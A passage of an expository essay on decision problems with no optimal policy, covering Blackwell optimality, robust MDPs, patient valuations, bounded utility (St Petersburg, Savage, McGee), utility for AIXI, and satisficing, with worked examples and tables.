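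In any finite MDP, the value of a deterministic stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such policies therefore have equal value either at every γ or at only finitely many, because a nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots. There are also only finitely many of these policies, so their ranking stops changing at some γ below 1. A policy that is best beyond that point stays best as γ approaches 1.

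The proof fails for the training problem only because there are infinitely many policies. Training for n + 1 steps is better than training for n exactly when γ is above n/(n + 1), so the ranking of each neighbouring pair changes only once as γ rises. But these changes happen at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, with no last one before 1. However close γ is to 1, the best length of training still changes infinitely many times as γ rises further, so no policy is Blackwell optimal. The 0-discount and average-overtaking criteria don't help either, because under both of them each length of training is worse than the next.

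Even in a finite MDP, γ may need to be very close to 1. In the alternating example, the agent should take c first only when γ is above about 0.980 if c = 1.01, or above about 0.9998 if c = 1.0001. This threshold approaches 1 as c approaches 1 from above, so no single γ is close enough to 1 for every finite MDP.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, bound the threshold for problems with whole-number rewards of limited size and transition probabilities with a limited common denominator. An agent that knows such a bound can pick any γ above it and solve an ordinary discounted problem. This may be slow, because standard methods take longer as 1/(1 − γ) grows. Allamigeon and colleagues cite earlier examples with n states in which 1/(1 − γ) must be on the order of 2 to the power n/3, roughly a million for 60 states.

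### When the probabilities are uncertain

Blackwell's theorem assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities. In a robust MDP, it knows only a range for them, and values each policy by its result under the worst probabilities in that range. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that a robust MDP with just three states and two actions can lack a Blackwell optimal policy.

Their example resembles the earlier problem of an agent with a dial, except that an adversary now sets the dial. The agent starts in a state with reward 0 and leaves with probability α at each step. The adversary chooses α. It also chooses the probability, at most α(1 − α), that the agent leaves at that step for a state with reward −1 at every step for ever. Otherwise, an agent that leaves goes to a state with reward 0 for ever. A smaller α lets the adversary make the bad state more likely once the agent leaves, but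 it also delays the losses, so discounting reduces them more. The worst α for the agent is about 0.09 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.01 at γ = 0.9999, and it approaches 0 as γ approaches 1.

Now the agent has two actions, each with its own range of probabilities, and the boundaries of the two ranges cross infinitely often as α approaches 0. As γ approaches 1, the worst case moves along both boundaries, and the safer action changes at each crossing. The values of the two actions therefore cross infinitely often, which cannot happen in an ordinary finite MDP because values there are ratios of polynomials in γ.

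The loss is slight, however. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that if the range for each state and action is independent of the others and includes its own boundary, there is one stationary policy whose worst-case value per step is within any chosen ε > 0 of the best once γ is close enough to 1. They also prove that a Blackwell optimal policy exists for virtually all the ranges that people use in practice, as opposed to artificial ones with oscillating boundaries.

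A more serious failure arises if the outcomes of several actions depend on the same unknown number. Suppose the adversary fixes a probability p. If the agent stops, it gets 1 per step for ever with probability p and 0 for ever otherwise. If it continues, it stays where it is with probability p, earning nothing, and otherwise gets 1 per step for ever. An agent that stops with a small probability ε at each step has an expected long-run average of at least 1 − ε, whatever p is, so a smaller ε gives a better guarantee. But an agent that never stops is guaranteed nothing, because p might be 1, in which case it waits for ever. No policy guarantees 1, so this agent has no optimal policy even under average reward.

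In a related game called the Big Match, discounting with γ close to 1 leads to the wrong policy. The adversary again fixes p in advance. Continuing gives a reward of 1 with probability p at each step, and stopping gives a reward of 1 forever with probability 1 − p and 0 forever otherwise. The agent can guarantee an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin at the first step to decide whether to stop immediately or never stop. The discounted solution is to stop with probability 1 − γ at every step. This agent is certain to stop eventually, and if p = 1 it then receives 0 forever. Its guaranteed long-run average is therefore 0 for every γ below 1.

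### Giving all the weight to the distant future

The criteria so far compare policies two at a time. Another approach is to give each stream of payoffs a single number without discounting, even if the stream's average never settles. Neyman (2023), in *Additive valuations of streams of payoffs*, works out what forms this assignment can take. He calls it a valuation if it meets three requirements: a stream that pays 1 at every step is worth 1, the value of the sum of two streams is the sum of their values, and a stream whose running total never falls behind another's is worth at least as much. Neyman calls the third requirement the time value of money principle. The idea is that someone who can save at no cost loses nothing by being paid early.

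An impatient valuation is a weighted average of the rewards, with weights that add up to 1 and never increase over time. Examples are discounting, rescaled so that a constant stream of 1 is worth 1, and the average of the first hundred rewards. A patient valuation gives no weight to any finite stretch of steps. The value it gives a stream lies between the lower and upper limits of the stream's running average. If the running average converges, the value is its limit. For the policy whose average swings between 1/3 and 2/3, one patient valuation may give 0.4 and another 0.6. Neyman proves that every valuation is impatient, patient or a mixture of the two.

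These disagreements between patient valuations do not matter in a finite MDP. Neyman's results imply that some stationary policy is optimal under all of them at once, as is any Blackwell optimal policy.

For mixtures the guarantee is weaker, and there may be no exactly optimal policy. Neyman shows that for any valuation and any ε, a finite MDP has a policy that is within ε of optimal and remains so if the valuation is slightly misjudged. Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, give a two-state example with no exact optimum. In the first state the agent can take 1 and stay, or take 0 and move to the second state, which pays 3/2 at every step forever. The valuation gives equal weight to a discounted average with γ = 1/2 and the long-run average.

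Moving raises the agent's long-run average reward from 1 to 3/2, but it also loses the agent a reward, and that loss matters less the later it comes. Moving at step n is worth 5/4 − (1/2)ⁿ⁺², which is 9/8 at the first step and rises towards 5/4, while never moving is worth only 1. The pattern is the same as in the bounded button, here in a problem with two states, bounded rewards and a valuation that meets all of Neyman's requirements.

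Under a purely patient valuation, moving at any step is worth 3/2, so the difficulty disappears. Flesch and colleagues then ask whether it returns if we drop the time value of money principle. They still use finite MDPs, but assign weights to sets of steps instead of single steps. Each step has weight 0, all the steps together have weight 1, and the combined weight of two sets that don't overlap is the sum of their weights. The long-run average is one such weighting, in which the odd-numbered steps have weight 1/2.

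Their example is an MDP with three states. At each odd step, the agent chooses between T, which gives a reward of 1 now and 0 at the next step, and B, which gives 0 now and 1 at the next step. After these two steps, the agent returns to the starting state and chooses again.

Half of the weighting counts only odd steps and measures the share of them at which the agent is paid. The other half counts only even steps, and puts its full weight on the multiples of 4, also on the multiples of 8, and so on for every higher power of 2. An agent that is paid at every multiple of 1,024, and at no other even step, therefore gets the maximum score on this half. Because no single step is a multiple of every power of 2, all of this half's weight lies beyond any given step.

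The agent does well on the odd half by choosing T nearly always. It can still do well on the even half if its occasional choices of B come just before the multiples of some power of 2. For example, it can choose B at steps 7, 15, 23 and so on, and T at every other odd step. It then misses one odd payment in four and is paid at every multiple of 8. The odd half is worth 3/4 and the even half 1, for an overall value of 7/8.

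| B chosen just before each multiple of | Share of choices that are B | Odd half | Even half | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (always B) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 7/8 |
| 1,024 | 1/512 | 511/512 | 1 | 1,023/1,024 |
| never (always T) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

If T has frequency 1 − ε and the agent places its Bs in this way, the average reward is 1 − ε at odd steps and 1 at even steps, so the policy's value is 1 − ε/2. Making B rarer always raises this value, but an agent that always chooses T gets no reward at even steps, and its value drops to 1/2.

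To earn 1, a policy would need the maximum score on both halves. The maximum on the odd half requires the agent to miss at most a negligible share of the odd payments, so the even steps at which it is paid have frequency 0. Flesch and colleagues build the even half as a limit of ordinary frequencies, measured among the multiples of 2, then of 4, then of 8 and so on. A set of steps with frequency 0 overall also has frequency 0 among the multiples of any one power of 2, so its weight in the limit is 0. The policy therefore gets nothing from the even half and earns 1/2. Randomising doesn't help, because the expected rewards in each pair still add up to 1. At most one of the two can be above 1/2, and the same argument applies to the steps where the expected reward is above 1/2.

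Nobody would choose this weighting for a practical purpose, and its authors describe it as delicately constructed. But it shows that having finitely many states and actions does not guarantee an optimal policy for every weighting that ignores the near future. The weighting violates the time value of money principle, as a comparison of two agents shows. An agent that always chooses T has a running total of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and so on. One that chooses B before each multiple of 4 has 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4. The first is never behind, yet this weighting gives it a value of 1/2 and the other a value of 3/4. Under any patient valuation that satisfies the principle, every policy in this problem is worth exactly 1/2, because each pair of steps yields a total reward of 1 whatever the agent does, and so every policy is optimal.

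## Bounding utility, and why a bound is not enough

An agent can also limit how much any outcome is worth to it. A utility function assigns a number to every complete outcome, and a bounded one keeps all these numbers between two fixed limits. The unbounded button and Armstrong's bargain both require that, for any number, some outcome is worth more, so a bound would rule them out as described. There are also older arguments for a bound that don't involve waiting.

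### The St Petersburg gamble

Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. You win $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* calculates the expected winnings as 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. A gambler who maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite price to play once. An older version of the entry mentions the philosopher Ian Hacking's estimate that few of us would pay even $25.

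In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli replied that an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. If utility is the base-2 logarithm of the winnings, the gamble is worth 2 units, the same as a guaranteed $4. But logarithms have no upper limit, so larger prizes can make the expected utility infinite. Prizes of 2², 2⁴ and 2⁸ dollars, for example, have utilities of 2, 4 and 8. The same is possible with any unbounded utility function, because some prize is worth at least 2, another at least 4, and so on.

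If utility is bounded, a gamble can be worth at most the bound, and may be worth far less. If each dollar up to $1,024 is worth 1 unit and further dollars are worth nothing, the original gamble is worth 11 units. If the limit is 2²⁰ dollars, just over a million, it is worth 21 units.

### Savage's axioms

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived the rule of maximising expected utility from seven axioms about preferences. The seventh deals with actions with infinitely many possible results. If you prefer action A to getting any one of action B's possible results for certain, the axiom requires that you consider A at least as good as B.

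Savage's axioms together imply that utility is bounded. To see why, suppose it is not, and let A be a St Petersburg gamble with prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on. A is better than any of its prizes, because its first N prizes alone contribute N units to its expected utility, and N can be as large as we like. Now let A⁺ be the same gamble with the first prize raised from 2 to 3. A is also better than every prize in A⁺, so by the seventh axiom A is at least as good as A⁺. But A⁺ pays more if the first flip lands heads and the same otherwise, so Savage's other axioms make it strictly better than A, which is a contradiction.

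Someone who wants unbounded utility can give up the seventh axiom. The other axioms still support expected utility for actions with finitely many possible results, but they don't guarantee it for gambles like A, so evaluating those gambles requires another rule.

### McGee's bets

The philosopher Vann McGee gave another argument for bounding utility in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look favourable to an agent but together guarantee a loss. McGee argued that an agent with unbounded utility will accept a Dutch book if it can make infinitely many bets.

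The table shows the bets from Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and the payoffs are in units of utility.

| Bet | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −4 | +12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −12 | +32 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 | +80 | 1 |
| All bets, without end | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

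Bet 2, for example, has a 1/2 chance of losing 4 and a 1/4 chance of winning 12, so its expected value is −2 + 3 = 1. Every later bet also has an expected value of 1. But if the first tails comes on toss 4, the agent wins 80 on bet 4, loses 80 on bet 5 and loses 1 on bet 1, for a net loss of 1 unit. The net loss is the same no matter which toss is the first to land tails, and the agent still loses 1 unit on bet 1 if tails never appears.

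Accepting the first n bets is worth n, and accepting them all is worth −1. The agent therefore faces much the same choice as with the unbounded button. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in *Trust in Bayes* (2008), where he compares McGee's bets to picking a positive whole number and receiving that much money. Arntzenius and colleagues treat the bets like the pieces of Satan's apple, because each one improves any finite set that lacks it, but no set is best. In their version, some sets cannot be assigned a value. For example, if the agent accepts only the odd-numbered bets, the running sum of its expected gains and losses does not converge.

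They also doubt that unbounded utility is to blame. Suppose the bookmaker splits each bet among many people, so that each can lose at most $1 and is half as likely to win a little over $2. These bets can be favourable even to people with bounded utility, as long as they value each dollar they might win as much as the dollar they might lose. The bookmaker is still certain to gain $1 overall. However, no single person is certain to lose here, whereas McGee's argument is about one agent who is.

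### An unknown environment

An agent can face a St Petersburg gamble without visiting a casino, because its uncertainty about the world can play the part of the coin. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proves this for agents like AIXI. An environment in his model is a fixed rule that takes the agent's actions so far and returns its next observation. He assumes that:

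1. The agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program can simulate.
2. Another program can calculate a positive lower limit on each of these probabilities from the environment's own program.
3. Utility is a real number that depends only on the endless sequence of observations.
4. Utility is "computably unbounded". A program can read a finite run of observations and certify that utility will be at least a certain number however the sequence continues, and there is no limit to the numbers it can certify.

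The fourth assumption must hold for the sequences that begin with what the agent has already observed. Any computable utility function that has no upper limit over those sequences satisfies it. De Blanc considers the third assumption perhaps the most questionable philosophically, since it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than about their families.

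Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

The proof relies on short programs that produce enormous numbers. Ten to the power of ten to the power of ten takes few symbols to write, and a slightly longer program can turn it into an environment that shows the agent observations worth at least that much. The lower limits on the probabilities shrink at a computable rate, but the largest output among the first n programs exceeds any computable function of n infinitely often. Infinitely many environments therefore have a probability times utility of at least 1, so the sum diverges.

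These environments produce the same observations whatever the agent does, so they contribute the same amount to every policy. Making utility grow slowly does not help, because even a logarithm is unbounded. The theorem does not apply if utility is bounded, as it is for a discounted sum of bounded rewards, or if the agent assigns zero probability to some computable environments.

### Bounded problems with no best option

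Armstrong objects that a bound does not guarantee a best option. In his example, an agent names a number r above 0 and receives 1 − r, so no choice is best. The bounded button is another example. Yudkowsky makes the same objection to McGee with an offer to exchange $0.50 today for $0.75 tomorrow, then for $0.875 the next day, and so on.

Bounding the utility can turn an unbounded problem into a bounded one that still has no optimal policy. Suppose a reward of t units has a utility of t/(t + 1,000). Pressing the unbounded button at step 1,000 then has a utility of 0.5, and pressing it at step 9,000 has a utility of 0.9. Pressing later is still always better, and never pressing still has a utility of 0. In Armstrong's bargain, any bounded utility that rises with the total leaves the order of the plans unchanged. One more day in Hell is still an improvement, and staying for ever is still the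 worst plan, though no longer infinitely bad.

The bounded button shows that utility can be bounded without having a maximum. This is easy to overlook because "bounded" sounds as if it means "having a maximum". *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay in favour of bounded utility, treats the two as equivalent.

Armstrong instead blames unlimited options. These are necessary for the problem, because a finite list of values always has a highest one, but they are not sufficient. If the agent may also name r = 0, it still has infinitely many options, and naming 0 is the best of them. Similarly, an agent with γ = 0.9 could press the unbounded button at infinitely many different times, and pressing it at step 9 or 10 is best. To tell whether an optimal policy exists, we need to know what happens in the limit to a sequence of improving policies.

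### When a best policy must exist

A list of policies converges to a limit policy if, for every n, all the policies from some point on the list match the limit policy for the first n steps. "Press at step 1", "press at step 2" and so on converge to never pressing. An optimal policy exists if two conditions hold:

- The set of available policies is compact: every infinite list of policies from the set contains an infinite sublist that converges to a policy in the set.
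- The value is upper semicontinuous: when a list of policies converges, the limit policy is worth at least as much as the level that the values on the list approach.

The proof starts with a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum. The first condition ensures that some subsequence converges to an available policy, and the second ensures that this policy is worth at least the supremum. No policy can be worth more than the supremum, so this policy is optimal. If every policy has a finite value, the supremum is therefore finite too.

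Upper semicontinuity allows the value to jump up in the limit but not down, and only a downward jump can leave the agent without a best policy. Suppose pressing a button gives a shock worth −1, no matter when the agent presses it, and never pressing is worth 0. Never pressing is the limit of policies that press later and later, and it is optimal because it is better than all of them.

The first condition holds whenever the agent has finitely many actions and finitely many possible observations at each step. With two of each, a policy makes one choice at the first step, two at the second (one for each observation) and four at the third. Each of these seven choices has two options, so there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to behave over three steps. The number of ways is finite for any fixed number of steps, so any infinite list of policies has a sublist whose policies agree on more and more of the initial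 steps and which therefore converges, as in Lattimore and Hutter's proof for discounted rewards.

Discounting bounded rewards meets the second condition because it gives a stronger property, continuity at infinity. With rewards between 0 and 1, two policies have values within 0.01 of each other if they agree for the first 66 steps at γ = 0.9, or the first 917 at γ = 0.99, so the value cannot jump in either direction. For the undiscounted bounded button, agreement over the first n steps does not guarantee values even within 0.4 of each other, however large n is. Pressing at step n + 1 agrees with never pressing for the first n steps, but is worth at least 1/2 more.

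Naming a number fails the first condition. The choices 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on converge, in the ordinary sense, to 0, which the agent is not allowed to name. The payoff 1 − r has no jumps, so allowing r = 0 would give the agent a best choice. The whole numbers fail in a different way, because 1, 2, 3 and so on do not converge to any number.

The bounded button satisfies the first condition but not the second. It offers only two actions at each step, and the limit policy of never pressing is available. However, that policy has value 0, while the values of the policies on the list approach 1. Adding an option cannot help, because the set already contains the limit policy.

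| Problem | Compact set of policies? | Does value jump down in a limit? | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name r above 0 and up to 1, receive 1 − r | no | no | none |
| Name r from 0 to 1, receive 1 − r | yes | no | r = 0 |
| Bounded button, γ = 1 | yes | yes | none |
| Bounded button, γ = 0.9 | yes | no | press at step 3 |
| Free waiting, γ = 1 | yes | yes | take the unit at any step |

The last row shows that an agent can have an optimal policy without meeting both conditions. Taking the unit is worth 1 at any step and never taking it is worth 0, so the value drops in the limit. An optimal policy still exists because every policy that takes the unit achieves the supremum.

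### What a bound does achieve

In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) trace Satan's apple and similar puzzles to what they call discontinuity at infinity. Roughly, some plausible principle seems to recommend each choice in a sequence, but the sequence converges to a choice whose utility is much lower than the limit of the utilities along the sequence. Upper semicontinuity forbids this downward jump.

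They argue that repeated reasoning of this kind puts the agent in a position much like having circular preferences. With the values used earlier, Eve prefers one piece of apple to none, two to one, and so on, but she prefers no pieces to all of them. Someone could give her every piece and then charge her up to 9 units to return to having none. A series of trades that drains an agent this way is called a money pump, and philosophers usually treat vulnerability to one as a sign of irrational preferences. Bartha and colleagues see no obvious defect in Eve's preferences. They consider whether agents could avoid the pump by binding themselves to a plan or by deliberating in a suitable way, and conclude that if such solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.

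A bound prevents the jump in McGee's bets but not in the bounded button. In McGee's bets, the jump comes from averaging over chance. Whichever toss first lands tails, the agent's total eventually settles at −1. If it is toss 3, for example, the total stays at −1 from bet 4 onwards. The expected total still keeps rising because the agent's largest wins become larger as they become rarer. The bounded button involves no chance, and the payoff itself drops.

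Lopez-Wild, building on lecture notes by the statistician David Freedman, explains how a bound prevents a set of favourable bets from adding up to a certain loss. Suppose the running totals stay within one fixed limit however the coin lands, and each settles as the bets continue. Then, by the dominated convergence theorem, the expected value of all the bets together is the limit, as n grows, of the expected value of the first n together. Limiting the size of each bet is not enough, because the totals could still grow without limit. A bounded utility function limits the worth of the total itself.

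Neel Krishnaswami, in the comments on *Trust in Bayes*, defends McGee on the grounds that a bound lets an agent choose by expected value and rely on the expected values to add up correctly over infinitely many bets. The bound also gives every policy a finite expected utility, so the agent never has to compare two infinities, which is an advantage even if no policy has the highest value.

Bounding utility can give the gambler in the tripling gamble a best time to stop, which she lacks without a bound. If winnings of w units have a utility of w/(w + 1,000), she does best to stop after six heads in a row. A seventh flip could triple her winnings from 729 to 2,187 units, but this would raise her utility only from about 0.42 to 0.69, which is not worth a one-in-two chance of losing everything. The button still has no best pressing time under the same utility function, because waiting to press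 it carries no such risk.

A bound also rules out some preferences that seem coherent. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a man called Methuselah who says he would take any nonzero chance of extra life, however small, over a certain $1 if the number of extra years were large enough. If he maximises expected utility, his utility must be unbounded. Yudkowsky objects that an agent with bounded utility will eventually refuse to accept a slightly lower chance of success in exchange for a vastly larger reward. For instance, if utility cannot exceed 1 and some reward already has a utility of 0.9999, the agent prefers a 50% chance of that reward to a 49.99% chance of anything else, assuming the other outcome of each gamble has a utility of 0.

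### Utility functions for AIXI

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI from maximising reward to maximising utility functions that depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. To guarantee an optimal policy, they require the utility function to be continuous. This means that, for any infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities among all histories sharing its first n steps must both approach its own utility as n grows.

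AIXI has finitely many actions and possible observations, so the compactness argument applies, and an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the need for continuity with an undiscounted example in which a button gives the same rewards as the one in Hutter's 2006 paper. The utility function in this example is well defined and bounded, but not continuous.

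Continuity on these histories also implies that utility is bounded. If there were histories with utilities above 1, 2, 3 and so on, some subsequence of them would converge to an endless history. For every n, the histories that share the first n steps of that endless history would then have no upper limit on their utilities. This contradicts continuity, which requires those utilities to approach the endless history's finite utility as n grows. De Blanc's theorem therefore does not apply to these agents.

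Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop making predictions after finitely many steps. One interpretation is that the agent dies at that point. The utility function must then also assign values to histories that end, and the continuity condition applies to them too. For example, an agent could not assign −1 to every life that ends, however long it lasts, and 0 to an endless life. Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the missing predictions as ignorance, in which case a pessimistic agent values each such history by its worst possible continuation.

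A discounted sum of rewards from a finite set is continuous, so ordinary discounting meets the requirement. So does a utility function that counts every reward in the first 1,000 steps equally and ignores later ones. The button with the shock does not meet it, because its value jumps up in the limit, but never pressing is still optimal there.

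## Settling for a good policy when none is best

An agent can keep undiscounted total reward as its objective and accept that no policy is optimal. There is then no best step at which to press the unbounded button, just as there is no largest whole number. But the agent still has to act, and some policies are far better than others, so it may be sensible to choose one that is good enough.

### Stopping within ε of the supremum

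If the supremum is finite, the agent can define "good enough" exactly by picking a small number ε and stopping as soon as the reward is within ε of the supremum. The bounded button's reward at step t is (1/2)ᵗ below its supremum of 1. In Gracely's version of the devil's offer, Ms C's chance of escape on day t is 1/(t + 1) below 1.

| ε | Press the bounded button at | Ms C plays on |
|---|---|---|
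| 0.1 | step 4 | day 9 |
| 0.01 | step 7 | day 99 |
| 0.001 | step 10 | day 999 |
| 0.000001 | step 20 | day 999,999 |

Dividing ε by ten delays the press by three or four steps, but it makes Ms C wait about ten times as long.

The rule works even if the agent decides again at every step. An agent that compared the reward with the supremum would wait for ever, but one that compares it with 0.99 presses at step 7.

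No ε is best, because a smaller ε always gives a better result and ε = 0 means never pressing. Choosing ε is much like naming a number r above 0 and receiving 1 − r. But the choice matters less as ε shrinks. An agent that settles for ε = 0.001 knows that a smaller ε could have gained it no more than 0.001.

With the unbounded button, the agent has no such assurance. Pressing at step 1,000 or step 1,000,000 falls infinitely far short of the supremum. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014) distinguishes two standards for what is good enough. An absolute standard is a fixed level, and a comparative standard is a reasonable percentage of the best possible improvement. For the bounded button, the agent meets a comparative standard of 99% at step 7. For the unbounded button, no pressing time meets that standard, because 99% of infinity is still infinity and every pressing time gives a finite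 reward.

With the unbounded button, the agent can meet an absolute standard, such as getting at least 1,000 units, by pressing at step 1,000. But the problem provides no reason to aim for 1,000 rather than a million, and an agent that aims for 1,000 gets 999,000 fewer units than one that aims for a million. Whatever level the agent picks, there is no limit to how much more it could have had by pressing later.

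### The case for satisficing

Economists call choosing a good enough option satisficing. Slote (1985) borrows one of their examples in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*. A man who is moving away puts his house up for sale at a price he finds satisfactory. He could ask for more, and he isn't worried that the house won't sell. He could use the extra money, but he is content with enough.

Slote points out that the economists did not go as far as he does. The economist Herbert Simon wrote that a firm with several options above the level it aspires to will choose the best of those it knows about. An agent at the unbounded button cannot follow this rule, because if it aspires to 1,000 units, every step from 1,000 onwards meets that level and none is best.

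Slote argues that it can be rational to turn down a better option that is known and available. Suppose there is a refrigerator of free snacks next to your desk. You would enjoy one, and you are not dieting or too busy to eat, but you feel fine as you are and don't take one. A snack may be too trivial to count as a real loss, so Slote turns to fairy tales in which someone with a single wish asks for enough money to keep his family in comfort, knowing he would be better off with more. Fairy tales are full of lessons about human folly, yet they don't generally present this wish as foolish.

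Slote remarks in a footnote that we are "necessarily satisficers" when we can wish for anything. Someone who is unsure how much good more money would do him can't know that any particular sum is the best to ask for. Slote allows one possible exception, wishing explicitly for one's own greatest future well-being. But if there is no limit to how well off a person can be, there is no greatest well-being to wish for.

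The man with the wish admits that more money would make him better off, so Slote rejects the suggestion that he gets no benefit from money beyond a certain amount. If that were true, the man's utility would have a maximum and he would have an optimal choice. For example, if the unbounded button's reward were worth nothing extra above 1,000 units, pressing at step 1,000 would be optimal. The man stops because he is moderate, but he still ranks the options the same way.

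*When to terminate a charitable trust?* (Landesman, 1995) describes a case in which stopping early leaves other people worse off. A fund for people in need earns compound interest, and people will still be in need in the future. Whenever the trustees spend the money, they could have helped more people by waiting longer. If the fund grows by 5% a year after inflation, it is worth about 130 times as much after a century and about 17,000 times as much after two. But if the trustees never spend it, they help nobody. Landesman ends by describing a real trust that he and some peers set up, which was meant to span a century.

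The fund also shows that moderation may give little guidance on when to stop. A man who wants a comfortable life can work out roughly what it costs, but trustees who want to relieve as much suffering as possible have no similar figure, because a larger fund could always relieve more.

### Knowingly taking less

Satisficing seems hardest to defend when choosing the better option requires no sacrifice. An undiscounted agent that presses the button at step 1,001 instead of step 1,000 gains 1 unit and loses nothing. In the symposium *Satisficing consequentialism* (Pettit and Slote, 1984), Philip Pettit argues that satisficing is irrational unless the agent has a special reason for it. Henden (2006), in *Is Genuine Satisficing Rational?*, distinguishes the common view that one may take a good enough option without knowing whether it is the best from the more radical view that one may take it while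 knowing of a better one. Henden argues that radical satisficing, on one interpretation, is always irrational.

The usual reply is that when no option is best, an agent will get less than it could have whatever it does. The complaint that it could have done better applies equally to pressing at step 1,000, pressing at step 1,001 and never pressing, so it gives no reason to refuse every pressing time.

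Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, calls these cases "Ever Better Situations" and gives the example of a genie who offers any degree of well-being you name. Tucker reports that the philosopher Roy Sorensen considers every choice in these situations irrational. Many others, including Pollock, who invented the EverBetter Wine, find it obvious that you can rationally name some arbitrarily high degree. Even if Sorensen is right, an agent has reason to prefer 1,000 units of well-being to 1, so calling both choices irrational does not help it decide.

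Tucker also doubts that these situations support satisficing. By his definition, a satisficer aims at a good enough amount for its own sake. Someone who names a very high number to the genie may want as much as possible and stop only because there is no highest number to name. Pettit could accept that choice, since the lack of a best option is plausibly a special reason. The agent at the button therefore doesn't need to rely on Slote's view of the snacks, where the moderate person declines the best option available.

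But an agent that presses at step 1 and takes 1 unit could give the same excuse, that every choice would have been suboptimal. To criticise that agent, we need a standard for how high is high enough, and we can't derive one from the lack of a best option.

### Letting a coin decide

An agent can avoid choosing a stopping step in advance by tossing a fair coin each time the reward on offer reaches a new power of two. It presses if the coin lands heads and waits for the next power of two if it lands tails. At the unbounded button, it tosses at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its chance of still waiting is 1 in 1,024 after ten tosses and shrinks towards 0 with further tosses, so it eventually presses with probability 1.

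This rule gives the same probabilities as the random pressing time described earlier, so its expected reward is infinite, as in the St Petersburg gamble. No fixed pressing time achieves this. Yet the agent earns only 2 units with probability 1/2, and at most 8 units with probability 7/8.

An agent can easily improve on the rule by shifting probability to later steps. If it skips the toss at step 2 and starts at step 4, it earns exactly twice as much for the same run of heads and tails. It can also use a coin that comes up "stop" less often. The table gives the chances of a large reward for different coins.

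| Chance of stopping at each toss | Chance of at least 1,024 units | Chance of at least 1,048,576 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| 1/10 | 38.7% | 13.5% |
| 1/100 | 91.4% | 82.6% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Every positive chance of stopping in the table gives an infinite expected reward, so expected value cannot rank them. But a lower chance makes every large reward more likely, unless the chance is 0, in which case the agent never presses. Choosing the coin is therefore another problem with no best answer.

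The infinite expectation is also sensitive to the coin's bias. If the agent stops with probability 0.6 at each toss instead of 0.5, its expected reward is only 6 units.

The agent may also prefer not to stop when the coin lands heads. At step 2, for example, it can take 2 units or keep tossing, which has an infinite expected reward. The same is true at every other step, so an agent that maximises expected reward at each step will follow the rule only if it can bind itself to do so.

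### Choosing among the policies an agent can carry out

Armstrong answers that a physical agent never has infinitely many options. Suppose you have an hour to think before you reply to God's first offer. You could do only finitely many things in that hour, such as resolving to refuse, resolving to leave after 1,000 days, or looking for a better way of counting days. Since you obey the laws of nature, each option leads to some length of stay in Hell, or to a range of lengths with certain probabilities. You can therefore estimate the expected utility of each option and choose the one with the highest.

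The best choice depends on whether you keep your resolutions. If you always do, resolving to leave after 1,000 days is worth 1,000 units. If you know that you will agree to one more day whenever God asks, any plan other than refusing at once leads to Hell for ever, so you should refuse the first offer, even though a more disciplined person should accept it.

Suppose an agent follows fixed rules and has m bits of memory, counting everything about it that can change. It then has only 2ᵐ possible internal states. Suppose also that every day in Hell looks the same. If the agent returns to an earlier state, it will repeat what it did before and never leave. It must therefore leave after at most 2ᵐ − 1 days or stay for ever. With 10 bits, the best it can do is leave after 1,023 days, for a total of 1,023 units. With 20 bits, it can last 1,048,575 days, or about 2,870 years.

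Armstrong connects the longest possible stay with Busy Beaver numbers. A Turing machine is a simple computer that follows a small table of rules and can write on an endless tape. The Busy Beaver number for n is the most steps that a Turing machine with n internal states can run, starting from a blank tape, and still stop. For one to five states, the numbers are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. For six states, the number is too large to write out in digits.

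They apply if the agent's program has a limited length but the agent has unlimited scratch paper. There are only finitely many programs of a given length, and some of them never leave Hell. Of the rest, the one that lasts longest is the best. The agent can be sure that this program exists, but to find it, the agent would have to know which of the programs still running will eventually stop, and no general method can determine this.

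Armstrong concludes that some agents are better than others at these problems. Of two agents with the same resources, one may happen to use a program that lasts vastly longer. More memory also raises the limit on how long an agent's program can last. He advises estimating the largest whole number you can calculate and store, and staying in Hell for that many days.

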